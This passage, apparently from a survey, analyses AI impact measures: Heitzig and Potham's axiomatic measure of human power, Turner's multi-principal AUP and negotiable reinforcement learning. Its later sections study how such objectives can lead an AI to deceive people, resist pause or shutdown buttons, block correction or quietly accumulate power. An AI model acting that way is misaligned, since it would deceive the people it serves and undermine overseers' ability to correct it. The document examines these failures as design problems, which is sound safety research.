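The approach also does not extend far beyond counting. Suppose a is better than b or c, and people rank sets by size but break ties by their best option. A person with only a is then poorer than a person with b and c. Giving the poorer person b makes the sets equal in size, but that person then becomes the richer one because a is the best option. No permitted transfer exists, so the two can never become equal. *On opportunity inequality measurement* finds that the transfer principle essentially cannot be extended to opportunity sets unless people simply count options. A designer who rejects counting because a second bus adds little to a first therefore cannot rely on the theorem.

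Another approach is to compare distributions by the options that appear in every person's set, as Herrero, Iturbe-Ormaetxe and Nieto (1998) do in *Ranking Opportunity Profiles on the Basis of the Common Opportunities*. In the earlier *Ranking Social Decisions without Individual Preferences on the Basis of Opportunities* (Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Herrero and Nieto, 1995), the number of these common options is the first criterion. Arlegi Pérez and Nieto Vázquez (1998), in *Equality of opportunities*, work out when distributions can be compared using only two numbers, one of which is the number of common options.

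A penalty based only on the abilities that everyone shares resembles the worst-off rule, but it protects those abilities instead of one person. It would apply if an AI removed the drill that A, B and C can all use, but not if the AI removed A's private lathe or anything else that only one person can use. It would also treat Cohen's locked room as a success, because all ten prisoners have the option to leave.

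## A measure of total human power derived from axioms

Heitzig and Potham listed conditions that a measure of total human power should satisfy and proved which formulas satisfy them, rather than choosing among existing rules. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), reaches nearly the same formulas with less proof and includes an experiment. In both versions, the AI's only objective is to raise this measure.

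The measure starts with one person's chance of reaching one goal. It then aggregates across that person's goals, all the people alive at a given moment, all future moments, and finally all possible futures.

### From one goal to one person

A person's capability for a goal g is the chance of reaching it, discounted for delay:

$$C_h^g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in state } s\\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb E\big[C_h^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

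Here h is the person, s′ is the next state and γ_h is the discount factor. With γ_h = 0.9, someone who is certain to reach a goal in three steps has a capability of 0.73, and someone with a 50% chance has 0.36. The AI calculates the expectation from its model of how people pursue each goal. The axioms for this step allow other formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the easiest one.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals a person might have:

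$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\,\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which makes reliable options count for more. At ζ = 2, four goals that each have a 50% chance of success add up to 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits, the same as a single certain goal. The logarithm follows from requiring that the bits for unrelated choices add up. Someone who can choose any of two films and any of four meals has eight combinations, or 3 bits, which is the 1 bit for films plus the 2 bits for meals. Undoing the logarithm gives 2^I, the effective number of goals within a person's reach.

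Because the AI models how people really behave, giving someone more options can reduce their power. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular other item. At ζ = 2, their power is greatest with a menu of 19 items, from which they pick the right one 53% of the time. With 100 items, the chance of picking the right one falls to 17%, and their power drops from 2.4 bits to 1.5.

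An AI that maximised empowerment, the measure behind Disempower-Grid, would offer people as many options as it could. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe an AI that can either let a person pursue any of four goals, or block all four and hand over a board of seven switches unrelated to those goals. Over three steps, the board gives the person 9 bits of empowerment, while letting them pursue the goals gives about 3.7. An AI maximising empowerment would therefore hand over the board, and the person couldn't attain anything they might want.

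### From one person to everyone

The total power of everyone alive at one moment is

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Each term in the sum measures one person's lack of power. At ξ = 1, someone with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, someone with 1 bit adds 1/2, and someone with 10 bits adds about 1/1,000. The total P rises as the sum falls, so the AI raises P most by helping people with little power.

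To apply this to the workshop, suppose A, B and C each have a list of 100 jobs, with the same chance of finishing every job on their own list. The table uses ζ = 2 and ξ = 1 and ignores delays and goals already attained:

| | A's bits | B's bits | C's bits | Sum of the terms | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6.00 | 4.64 | 2.00 | 0.31 | 1.71 |
| Plan 1 | 6.34 | 5.17 | 0.00 | 1.04 | −0.06 |
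| Plan 2 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 4.00 | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| Plan 3 | 6.00 | 4.34 | 2.53 | 0.24 | 2.07 |

Plan 2 ranks first and plan 1 last. C's term makes up most of the sum under inaction and nearly all of it under plan 1. Plan 2 cuts A's effective number of jobs from 64 to 25, but this raises A's term only from 0.016 to 0.04, while C's term falls from 0.25 to 0.06. The formula ranks situations in the same way as the p-mean of people's effective numbers of goals with p = −ξ, so it belongs to a family the designer already knows.

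Adding up individuals' power in this way misses what people can do only as a group, such as moving a heavy table. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest basing the total on the power of every possible group, measured by what its members could achieve together. The number of groups grows quickly, from seven for three people, counting each person as a group of one, to more than a million for twenty.

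### Which axioms force the formula

Heitzig and Potham propose nine conditions for combining people's power:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Individualism | Only the individuals' power matters |
| Anonymity | It doesn't matter who has which amount |
| Monotonicity | If anyone gains power, the total rises |
| Independence | People whose power is the same in two situations don't affect how the situations compare |
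| Disempowerment focus | Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing |
| Delay invariance | Discounting everyone's capabilities by the same factor doesn't change the ranking |
| Inequality aversion | Moving power from someone with more to someone with less raises the total, as long as it doesn't reverse who has more |
| Limited trade-off | Some losses are too large for any gain to one other, equally powerful person to make up |
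| Additivity | For one person alone, the totals from unrelated choices add up |

The conditions from individualism to independence imply that the AI can rank situations by giving each person a score f(I) and adding up the scores. The disempowerment focus condition also requires the score to approach zero from below as power grows without limit.

Delay invariance then restricts the shape of f. A common delay multiplies every capability by the same factor. Because power is a logarithm, this subtracts the same number of bits from everyone's power, and the ranking must not change as a result. Up to constants, the only scores that satisfy this are I, 2^(ξI) and −2^(−ξI). Heitzig and Potham use either inequality aversion or limited trade-off to select −2^(−ξI). The outer logarithm comes from additivity. It expresses the total in bits and doesn't affect the ranking of situations at one moment.

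Disempowerment focus already excludes the alternatives, because I and 2^(ξI) both grow without limit. A designer who accepts disempowerment focus, delay invariance and the first four conditions gets inequality aversion without having to assume it separately. The case for this formula over a plain sum of bits therefore rests largely on the claim that unlimited power should add nothing. Someone who thinks that one person's tenth bit matters as much as another's first will reject that claim, and the proof gives them no reason to change their mind.

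The axioms also do not fix the value of ξ. A small gain in bits counts 2^ξ times as much for a person with one bit less, so a designer can choose ξ to make the rule almost insensitive to inequality or almost identical to the worst-off rule while satisfying every condition.

### A person's last bit of choice

One bit of power is a choice between two certain goals. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k other people have 1 bit each, nothing they gain can make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0, provided that

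$$k\le 2^{\xi}-1$$

This protects the person against one other at ξ = 1, three at ξ = 2 and seven at ξ = 3. Before the change, k + 1 people each add 2^(−ξ) to the sum, which comes to at most 1 when k is within the limit. Afterwards, the person with no choice left adds 1 alone, and the others still add something, however powerful they become. The sum therefore rises, which means total power falls.

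Beyond the limit, the protection fails quickly. At ξ = 1, three people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1.5. If the AI takes away one person's choice and gives the other two five certain goals each, the sum falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so the AI should do it. To stop the AI from taking one person's last choice to benefit 1,000 others who also have 1 bit each, the designer needs a ξ of about 10. A gain then counts about 1,000 times as much for someone with one bit less, which is effectively the worst-off rule.

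People who already have a lot of power are less likely to outweigh another person's last choice. At ξ = 1, even 512 people with 10 bits each can't, because together they add only 0.5 to the sum and can gain no more than that. The AI can more easily offset one person's loss with another's gain when both have many options. In the 2025 version, which sets ξ to 1, it can make up for taking one of a person's many options by giving two to someone with equally many, or five to someone with twice as many.

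Heitzig and Potham concede that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme. In a large population with little power, the worry that it is too weak is at least as serious, because a fixed ξ protects a person's last choice against only a fixed number of others.

### Dividing a resource

Inequality aversion in power doesn't always lead to equal shares of resources. Suppose the AI divides an amount M between two people, and f(m) is the power in bits that a person gets from a share m. The AI then minimises

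$$2^{-\xi f(m)}+2^{-\xi f(M-m)}$$

If each unit of the resource gives a person one bit of power, an equal split is best. With two people, four units and ξ = 1, equal shares give a sum of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while giving everything to one person gives 0.06 + 1 = 1.06, which is worse because a lower sum is better. An equal split is also best when each extra unit adds less power than the one before.

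The result can change if the first units bring very little. A kiln firing is an example, because half the fuel for a firing is of almost no use to a potter. Suppose power is the square of the resource and ξ = 1. Lower sums are better:

| Amount to divide | All to one person | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.64 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The 2025 version reports only that the AI gives everything to one person when the amount is 1. The sums and the rows for 0.8 and 2 were calculated for this example from the same formula. With 0.8 units, equal shares would give each person only 0.16 bits, whereas one person could have 0.64. With 2 units, half the total gives a person 1 bit, and leaving someone with nothing is the worse choice, as it is above about 1.9 units.

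Raising ξ makes the AI switch to equal shares at smaller amounts of the resource, but ξ must be about 5.5 before it shares 0.8 units equally. The split also depends on f. When Heitzig and Potham added a small logarithmic term to f, which makes having nothing infinitely bad, the AI gave about 14% of the resource to one person and the rest to the other. A designer therefore can't promise equal shares without knowing how the resource turns into power.

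### Adding time and chance

An AI that considered only the present might give people more power today at the cost of much less tomorrow. Long-term power therefore combines P over all future moments u and takes an expectation over how the future might go:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\,\mathbb E\bigg[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\bigg]$$

The AI's own discount factor is γ_r, η sets its aversion to unequal power over time, and ρ sets its aversion to uncertainty. For both time and chance, the axioms allow formulas that favour variation, oppose it or are neutral. Heitzig and Potham choose to oppose it, so these parts of the measure reflect a preference that the axioms don't require. At η = ρ = 1, a steady 2 bits scores higher than 1 bit today and 3 tomorrow if the discount is small, and higher than an even chance of 1 or 3.

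Giving the distant future a lot of weight makes the AI very protective. In one example from the 2025 version, a person can effectively reach 100 goals, and the AI can supply a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but with γ_r = 0.99 the AI supplies it only if the chance that the person takes it at any step is below about one in a million.

The formula combines people first and moments afterwards. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham reverse the order. They first combine each person's power over their whole life, then combine the lives:

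$$L_h(s_t)=-\log_2\,\mathbb E\bigg[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_{rh}^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta I_h(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\bigg],\qquad L'=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi L_h}$$

The factor γ_rh can differ between people, for instance to reflect life expectancy.

An invented example shows what the order changes. A and B want a bench for two days, and having it raises a person's power that day from 1 bit to 3. The AI can give it to A on both days, have them take turns, or close the workshop on the first day and provide two benches on the second. Lower scores are better, and the table ignores discounting:

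| | A's bits | B's bits | People first (ξ = 1, η = 2, ρ = 1) | Lives first (ξ = 2, η = 1, ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always has the bench | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| They take turns | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Both wait a day | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1.06 | 0.78 |

If the AI combines across people first, it is indifferent between taking turns at the bench and giving A the bench on both days, whatever the parameters, because on each day one person has 3 bits and the other has 1, and anonymity means that it doesn't matter who has which. It does try to avoid a day on which everyone has little power. If it combines across each person's life first, it prefers turns to a permanent advantage for A but is indifferent to whether people's bad days coincide. If ξ, η and ρ are all 1, both orders give all three schedules the same score.

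A designer worried about one person repeatedly losing out should therefore combine lives first. Heitzig and Potham combine people first, for mostly practical reasons. Doing so gives a figure for humanity's total power at each moment, which helps in comparing generations and can serve as the AI's reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. They add that economists who study growth and climate usually combine people first, while philosophers of welfare more often start with whole lives.

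### A limit instead of a target

An AI that tries to maximize this measure has a reason to redistribute power even when nobody has asked it to. In the workshop, doing nothing scores 1.71 and plan 2 scores 2.81, so the AI would rearrange the room even if it had no other reason to enter.

The AI could instead pursue an ordinary task and use the measure only to rule out some ways of doing it. The simplest version forbids any fall in L, but Heitzig and Potham warn that the AI might then have no permitted course of action. Their more developed version permits an action if it satisfies

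$$\mathbb E\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]\;\le\;\frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

The right-hand side is the discounted total that would result if people's present power lasted forever. The left-hand side is the total the AI expects after the action. An action is therefore permissible if, over the long run, it leaves people with at least as much total power as they have now.

Suppose each workshop plan has certain and permanent results. The AI may then follow any plan with a P of at least 1.71. This rules out plan 1 and lets the AI choose between plans 2 and 3 by how well they serve its task. It may leave A alone, which it could not do if it had to maximise P.

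This is close to an impact penalty with present power as the baseline, except that it is a fixed limit, so no task reward can justify breaking it. The limit applies only to total power, so it allows A's loss under plan 2 because C's gain outweighs it. A designer who wants to protect each person would need a separate limit for each.

As with a starting-state baseline, the AI is responsible for losses it doesn't cause. If the workshop's lease is about to end, everyone's power will fall whatever the AI does, so the AI may have no permissible action.

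### The experiment

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in one small grid world. A simulated person wants to reach a cell behind a locked door that only the robot can open, once it has fetched a key. The robot doesn't know where the person wants to go and treats every open cell as a possible goal.

The program first learned how the person would act for each possible goal. With ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and η = 1.1, the robot then learned by trial and error which actions increased the person's long-term power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

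The experiment shows that an AI can learn a useful sequence of actions without knowing a person's goal. It doesn't test the rule for combining people, because with only one person, P is ξ times that person's power. Opening the door also leaves nobody worse off. A version of Disempower-Grid with this objective would be more informative, because the robot would have to choose between a user and a bystander, and researchers could vary ξ. The 2026 version of the paper contains no experiments. It leaves large-scale methods and tests to a later paper and calls for independent researchers to try to make the approach fail.

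### Deception, shutdown and other problems

The measure can reward an AI for deceiving people. In an example from the 2025 version, two people each have one goal and can either press ahead or give way. If both press ahead, each succeeds with probability 1/6. If only one does, that person succeeds for certain and the other with probability 1/3. If both give way, each succeeds with probability 3/4. Someone who expects the other to press ahead does better by giving way, so the AI can get both to give way by convincing each that the other will press ahead. The measure ranks this result above either outcome in which both people's expectations are correct.

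A plain sum would reward the same lie, because the chances add up to 1.5 instead of 1.33. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty on the gap between what people expect of one another and what the AI predicts they will do. The designer would also have to choose the size of this penalty.

The AI may also resist being switched off. In the paper's calculations, a person has an effective 100 goals with the AI's help and 90 without it, and a working pause button adds one more. The AI keeps the button working if the chance that the person pauses it at a given step is below about 1 in 11. This limit falls as the AI becomes more useful. If the person would have only 50 goals without the AI, the same formula puts the limit at about 1 in 100, because the button still adds only one goal while a pause takes away half.

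The AI is stricter about a button that would destroy it, because its help would be lost permanently. In the 2025 version, a person with 100 goals has a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing this button at each step. The AI leaves the button working only if the person would keep at least about 92 of those goals without the AI.

The AI may also gain power for itself without aiming to. Suppose it opens boxes of ten switches, and people can read the labels on only three switches in each box. It hands over those three and opens the next box, because passing on switches that people can't use would waste time. After ten boxes, people control 30 switches and the AI controls 70. The measure has no term for the AI's own power, so this imbalance lowers the measure only if it reduces what people can do.

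Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. That answer assumes the measure is right, but they think it almost certainly leaves out some aspects of power. They would therefore have the AI choose higher-scoring actions more often instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. They also warn that errors in the AI's model of the world, or in its list of possible goals, could lead it to believe convenient falsehoods about how much power people have.

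An appendix avoids the list of goals by treating every state in the AI's model as a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise don't claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself. They say a companion manuscript studies how an AI with such an objective could manipulate the choice of goals it uses to measure people's power.

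## Keeping an AI system able to serve several principals

Heitzig and Potham want an AI to protect what people can do for themselves. In a 2021 workshop talk, *conservative agency with multiple stakeholders*, Alex Turner proposed that an AI instead protect its own ability to produce value for each of its principals, the people it acts for. Turner had helped develop attainable utility preservation (AUP), and this proposal is called multi-principal AUP.

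An AI can remain able to serve its principals while taking away their ability to act for themselves. Suppose a household AI takes over the kitchen and keeps everyone out, but can still cook whatever any member of the household might ask for. The members can no longer cook for themselves, but Turner's measure shows no loss because the AI can serve them as well as before. The measure also leaves out a neighbour who used to borrow the oven, because the neighbour isn't a principal. The advantage of the method is that it needs less information, since the AI only has to estimate what it could achieve itself for each principal's goal and doesn't need a model of how each person acts.

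### Tea and coffee

In Turner's example, one principal values only tea and the other only coffee. The AI starts in a flexible state, in which it makes one cup of each per step. It can switch to making two cups of one drink, but it can't switch back. If coffee has weight θ and tea has weight 1 − θ, the states compare as follows:

| State | Coffee per step | Tea per step | Weighted sum | At θ = 0.6 |
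|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coffee only | 2 | 0 | 2θ | 1.2 |
| Tea only | 0 | 2 | 2(1 − θ) | 0.8 |

Turner takes the weighted sum from Harsanyi's theorem, which applies here if the principals share the same beliefs and discount factor. At θ = 0.6, the AI permanently gives up the ability to make tea. The flexible state is optimal only at θ = 0.5, where it ties with the other two. Two principals who bargain over θ will therefore usually end up with an AI that can make only one drink.

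This may be acceptable if they never deal with each other again. Turner is concerned that people often do, because they acquire new things or change their minds. He adds to the example a gem that the tea principal may find. The tea principal has no use for it, but the coffee principal values it as much as 1,000 cups of coffee. The two can agree that the AI will stay flexible for one step. If the gem turns up, the tea principal hands it over and may then reprogram the AI to make only tea. If it doesn't, the AI switches to making only coffee.

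With a discount factor of 0.9, the coffee principal loses one cup by waiting the extra step. A trade would bring them a gem worth 1,000 cups in return for future coffee worth about 20 cups, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a gem is more than about 1 in 900. If the AI has already switched to coffee, the coffee principal can no longer offer tea in exchange for the gem, and so loses the most from a specialisation that seemed to benefit them.

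An AI could work this out if its designers gave it a model of everything the principals might later own, want and trade. Turner thought such a model would be hard to specify and the resulting problem hard to compute, so he looked for a rule that would make the AI act as if the principals would renegotiate.

### A bonus for later agreements

Turner adds a bonus for attainable value to the weighted sum:

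$$R'(s)=\theta u_C(s)+(1-\theta)u_T(s)+\frac{p}{1-p}\Big[\theta V_C(s)+(1-\theta)V_T(s)\Big]$$

Here u_C and u_T are the coffee and tea the AI makes in state s. V_C and V_T are its attainable values for coffee and for tea. At each step, the AI receives new instructions with probability p. The AI maximises R′ with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ.

The formula comes from a problem with a single principal, which *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) works out in full. An AI serves one designer but doesn't yet know the designer's goal, which the designer reveals with probability p at each step. Until then, the AI can expect only the average reward over the possible goals, but once it knows the goal, it can pursue it and collect the full attainable value. Weighting the average reward by 1 − p and the attainable value by p, then dividing the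 sum by 1 − p, gives R′. The discount factor shrinks because later rewards that the AI collects in ignorance matter only if the designer still hasn't revealed the goal by then. A designer who expects to give new instructions after about ten steps would set p to 0.1.

The same paper rewrites the bonus as an impact penalty by subtracting the attainable value the AI would have had under some default policy. The AI can't affect that amount, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. The penalty's strength λ is then p/(1 − p), the odds that new instructions arrive at a given step. This gives λ a meaning it lacked in AUP, where designers had to find a suitable value by trial. However, Turner and colleagues did not derive AUP itself from the model, and they describe choosing the baseline as still more of an art than a science.

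They also tested AUP against the model in two small grid worlds. One AI used AUP, another maximised only its task reward, and after ten steps each learned its real goal. The AUP agent scored higher for 78% of 1,000 random goals in a world where the AI can push a crate into a corner, but for only 49% in a world with a pacing human. The researchers were unsure why the results differed. Keeping options open clearly helped in one of the two worlds, and both had a single designer.

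### When the AI keeps both drinks

Turner's notes don't say which weights would lead the AI to stay flexible. The figures here are a separate calculation from his formula, with γ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and attainable value counted from the current state. In the flexible state, the AI could make one cup of either drink now and two per step afterwards, so both attainable values are 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Once it makes only coffee, they are 20 for coffee and 0 for tea. The bonus multiplies these by 1/9, which gives

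$$\text{flexible: } 1+\tfrac{19}{9}=3.11 \qquad\quad \text{coffee only: } 2\theta+\tfrac{20\theta}{9}=4.22\,\theta$$

The AI stays flexible if θ is below about 0.74 and, by the same calculation for tea, above about 0.26. The range depends on how soon the AI expects new instructions:

| p | Average wait for new instructions | AI keeps both drinks if θ is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.46 and 0.54 |
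| 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.26 and 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.09 and 0.91 |
| Close to 1 | 1 step | 0.05 and 0.95 |

The bonus clearly improves on the plain sum, but it still doesn't protect a principal with little weight. If the tea principal's weight is 0.1 and p is 0.1, the AI gives up tea immediately, and the trade for the gem can't happen. At this discount factor, no value of p protects a principal whose weight is below 0.05. The formula uses θ to weight both what each principal gets now and what the AI could do for them later. But tea was worth preserving because the principals' bargaining positions might change, so their present weights are a poor guide to whose options will matter.

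A designer could apply the worst-off rule to the bonus alone, replacing the weighted average of the two attainable values with the lower one. The flexible state still scores 3.11, while making only coffee scores at most 2, because the AI can no longer make any tea. At p = 0.1 the AI would then stay able to make both drinks, whatever the weights. This overcorrects, because even a principal with no weight could stop the AI from specialising. The rule also fails if the AI can't serve one of the principals in any state, because the lower value is then always 0 and the bonus disappears.

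### What the proposal leaves open

Turner had spent fewer than 20 hours on the idea and didn't plan to continue. He thought it plausible that the method would work about as easily as ordinary AUP, but also plausible that he had missed something crucial. In particular, he hadn't thought much about more than two principals.

Adding a third principal makes it possible for two of them to gain at the expense of the other. Suppose the AI makes one cup each of tea, coffee and cocoa, and can switch to 1.5 cups each of any two drinks or three cups of one. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1 as before, staying fully flexible scores 4.11. Dropping cocoa scores 4.67 times the combined weight of tea and coffee. The AI therefore drops cocoa if its weight is below about 0.12, even when tea and coffee have equal weights and neither principal alone could get the AI to specialise.

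The formula also takes each principal's objective as given, and Turner lists specifying those objectives among the unsolved problems. A principal can gain by exaggerating, as under a plain sum. For example, a tea principal with a weight of 0.2 would lose tea at p = 0.1, but could keep it by reporting twice the true value of every cup, which has the same effect as raising the weight to 0.33.

It also isn't always obvious who the principals are. Fickinger and colleagues attribute part of the chatbot Tay's failure to a conflict between its creators, who wanted it to imitate a normal person, and its users, who wanted entertainment. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems built on language models, lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as possible principals. It treats whose interests take precedence as a governance choice that technical work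 can't settle. Current software often doesn't represent several users separately. The interfaces that *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) evaluates put everyone's messages into a single user role, with names in the text to show who wrote what.

Two further gaps arise because an AI that can do something may not do it. First, if there are several AIs, one AI's ability to make tea doesn't mean that it will let another make tea. Second, an AI that can serve every principal is of little use if they can't redirect it. The 2022 model leaves out the second problem by assuming that the designer's message arrives with a fixed probability whatever the AI does. Turner and colleagues warn that a real AI might block correction to pursue its present objective, or wander so far away that people can't easily reach it.

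With several principals, the AI must also determine whose corrections to accept. If the coffee principal can redirect it on their own, the tea principal gains little from the AI's flexibility. But an AI that obeys anyone who gives it an order is easy to misuse. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, designing an AI that accepts correction from legitimate authority and still refuses harmful instructions is an unsolved problem.

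### Weights that follow accurate predictions

Turner's θ stays fixed until the principals renegotiate. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) instead write the changes into the original agreement. They build on the proposal from *Servant of Many Masters* that the AI should shift its priorities towards the principal whose predictions come true. They aim for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, as judged by each principal's own beliefs before the AI starts.

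Their example resembles the bet on a delivery of wood or metal, except that the principals can also share. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Cutting the cake in half gives each of them a value of 20, but each expects 27 if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green.

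Fixed weights can't produce this bet, because a robot that maximises a weighted sum gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is at least 2/3, and gives it to Bob only if her weight is at most 1/3. Under the rule of Desai and colleagues, the AI chooses its action to maximise

$$w_1\,P_1(o\mid a)\,\mathbb E_1[U_1]+w_2\,P_2(o\mid a)\,\mathbb E_2[U_2]$$

The principals agreed on the weights w_1 and w_2 at the start. P_j(o | a) is the probability, under principal j's beliefs, of everything the AI has observed so far, given its past actions. The expectation E_j of principal j's utility U_j also uses that principal's beliefs. When the cake looks red, equal starting weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. If the principals have the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and the weights never change. Harsanyi's theorem covers this case.

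The experiment uses a grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants the AI to reach one goal and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach another and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2. On a lake where moves always succeed, the AI first headed for principal 2's goal. Each successful move multiplied the ratio of principal 2's weight to principal 1's by 0.8, so after eight moves the ratio had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value, and the AI turned towards principal 1's goal. On a slippery lake, the first move failed. Principal 1 had given failure zero probability, so principal 1's weight dropped to zero, and no later observation could restore it.

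Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal expected from the AI along the way. Principal 2's expectations fell sharply once the AI changed direction, and principal 1's collapsed at the first slip. The researchers recognise that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation, but they assume that nobody does, whereas Turner expects people to want new terms. Shifting weights can also destroy the options that Turner wants to preserve. If the coffee principal thought an observation nine times as likely as the tea principal did, equal weights would become 0.9 and 0.1, and the AI in his example would give up tea even with the bonus.

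A conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* doubted that people would accept such terms, since they often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else. The reviewer also thought it impractical to assume that the AI knows everyone's beliefs. Another reviewer saw an advantage in the rule because it gives principals a reason to supply beliefs that fit reality. That discourages lying about predictions, but principals can still lie about what they want.

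*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* argues that the bargain wastes value when the AI knows more than its principals. In the cake example, if the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, it knows that the bet gives each person 15 on average, less than the 20 each would get from half a cake. The paper suggests bringing the principals' beliefs together before combining their goals.

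It also gives a different reason for weights to change. When principals discount the future at different rates, an AI can stick to its original plan only if it multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor at every step. An impatient principal's share then shrinks towards zero, and the preferences people had on the first day determine everything the AI does afterwards. As a compromise, the paper proposes historical discounting, which mixes the accumulated weights with the original ones at each step. Suppose two principals start with equal weights and have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. If the mix is nine parts accumulated weight to one part original weight, the impatient principal's weight levels off at a fifth of the other's.

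## Whether other AI agents should count, and how many times

The protected agents in the workshop have all been people, but those in the oil-leaking truck example also included a beaver and a raccoon. The formulas work for any agents the designer lists, which could include other AI systems.

Heitzig and Potham count only humans. In their model, one robot acts among a fixed set of people, so a second robot would be part of the surroundings, like a door or a lift, and would matter only if it changed what people could do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues want an AI to consider other acting agents of any kind, and even processes such as climate and waterways. Their formulas allow this because the acting AI needs only a value function for each thing it considers, and a designer can write one for a river by rewarding clean water.

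A designer might add an AI agent to the list because it works for people, because it has interests of its own, or because protecting it makes it more willing to cooperate.

### AI agents that work for people

Suppose A has a robot assistant that fetches materials. The acting AI needs an electrical socket and can take either the one the assistant uses for charging or one beside B's bench. Taking the assistant's socket lowers A's chance of finishing a job by 0.20, while taking the other lowers B's chance by 0.30. If only people count, the AI takes the assistant's socket because that does less damage.

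Now suppose the assistant has its own entry on the list. Its goal is to complete A's errands, and its chance of doing so also falls by 0.20. Taking its socket now counts as a loss of 0.40, because A's loss is counted twice, so the AI takes B's socket, although B loses more than A would have. If A replaced the assistant with ten smaller robots that all needed the socket for the same errands, the loss could count eleven times. People who can afford many assistants would get the most protection.

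The designer can avoid this double counting by leaving the assistant off the list and including its help when calculating what A can attain. The river can be double counted too. If people downstream drink the water, pollution already lowers their attainable value, so listing the river separately counts the damage twice.

An entry of this kind is still useful when the designer can't list the people behind it. An AI that cleans hospital corridors may have no data on the patients, but it can detect a delivery robot waiting to get past. The robot's chance of completing its round stands in for the patients' interest in getting their medicine. But the robot's entry should replace the patients' entries, and its weight should depend on how many people the robot serves and how urgently they need its deliveries.

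### AI agents with interests of their own

An AI system might also be a moral patient, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility of this by about 2035. They give two routes by which it could happen. The first is consciousness, meaning that the system has experiences. The second is robust agency, which involves advanced forms of planning, reasoning and choosing actions.

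Each route needs a moral premise, that the capacity is enough to make something a moral patient. It also needs a factual premise, that certain computations are enough to produce the capacity and that some near-future AI systems will perform them. For consciousness, one candidate for these computations is a global workspace, in which one part of a system makes information available to all the others. Long and colleagues argue that nobody can confidently rule these premises out, and that companies should therefore start assessing their systems. They don't claim that any of the premises is true.

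If people treat AI agents as objects when they are in fact moral patients, they may harm them on a huge scale, as Long and colleagues think the farming industry has done with animals. If people give moral status to agents that lack it, they may use up resources that humans and animals need, and may grant legal and political rights that the agents could use against human interests. Long and colleagues think it is usually safer to assume that animals matter, but they don't think such a simple rule works for AI.

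Even if an AI system has interests, an impact penalty may not protect them. The penalty protects what an agent can attain, but a system that can suffer may need relief more than it needs options. Robust agency gives a better reason to protect options, because a system that matters because it pursues goals loses something when it can no longer pursue them. The capacity to suffer and robust agency therefore support different entries on the list. Long and colleagues leave open what is good or bad for an AI system and how much it matters.

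Developers have responded differently. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it has publicly released, partly because the models might have morally relevant preferences. That year, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious.

A designer could multiply an AI agent's weight by the probability that it has interests. At a probability of 1%, a loss of 0.30 to the agent would count as 0.003. This works if the designer adds up the weighted values. But under a rule that prioritizes the worst-off agent, a small weight can give an agent more priority, as with the caring coefficients. An attainable value of 0.80 shrinks to 0.008, which makes the agent look worse off than nearly everyone else.

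### Protection as a way to secure cooperation

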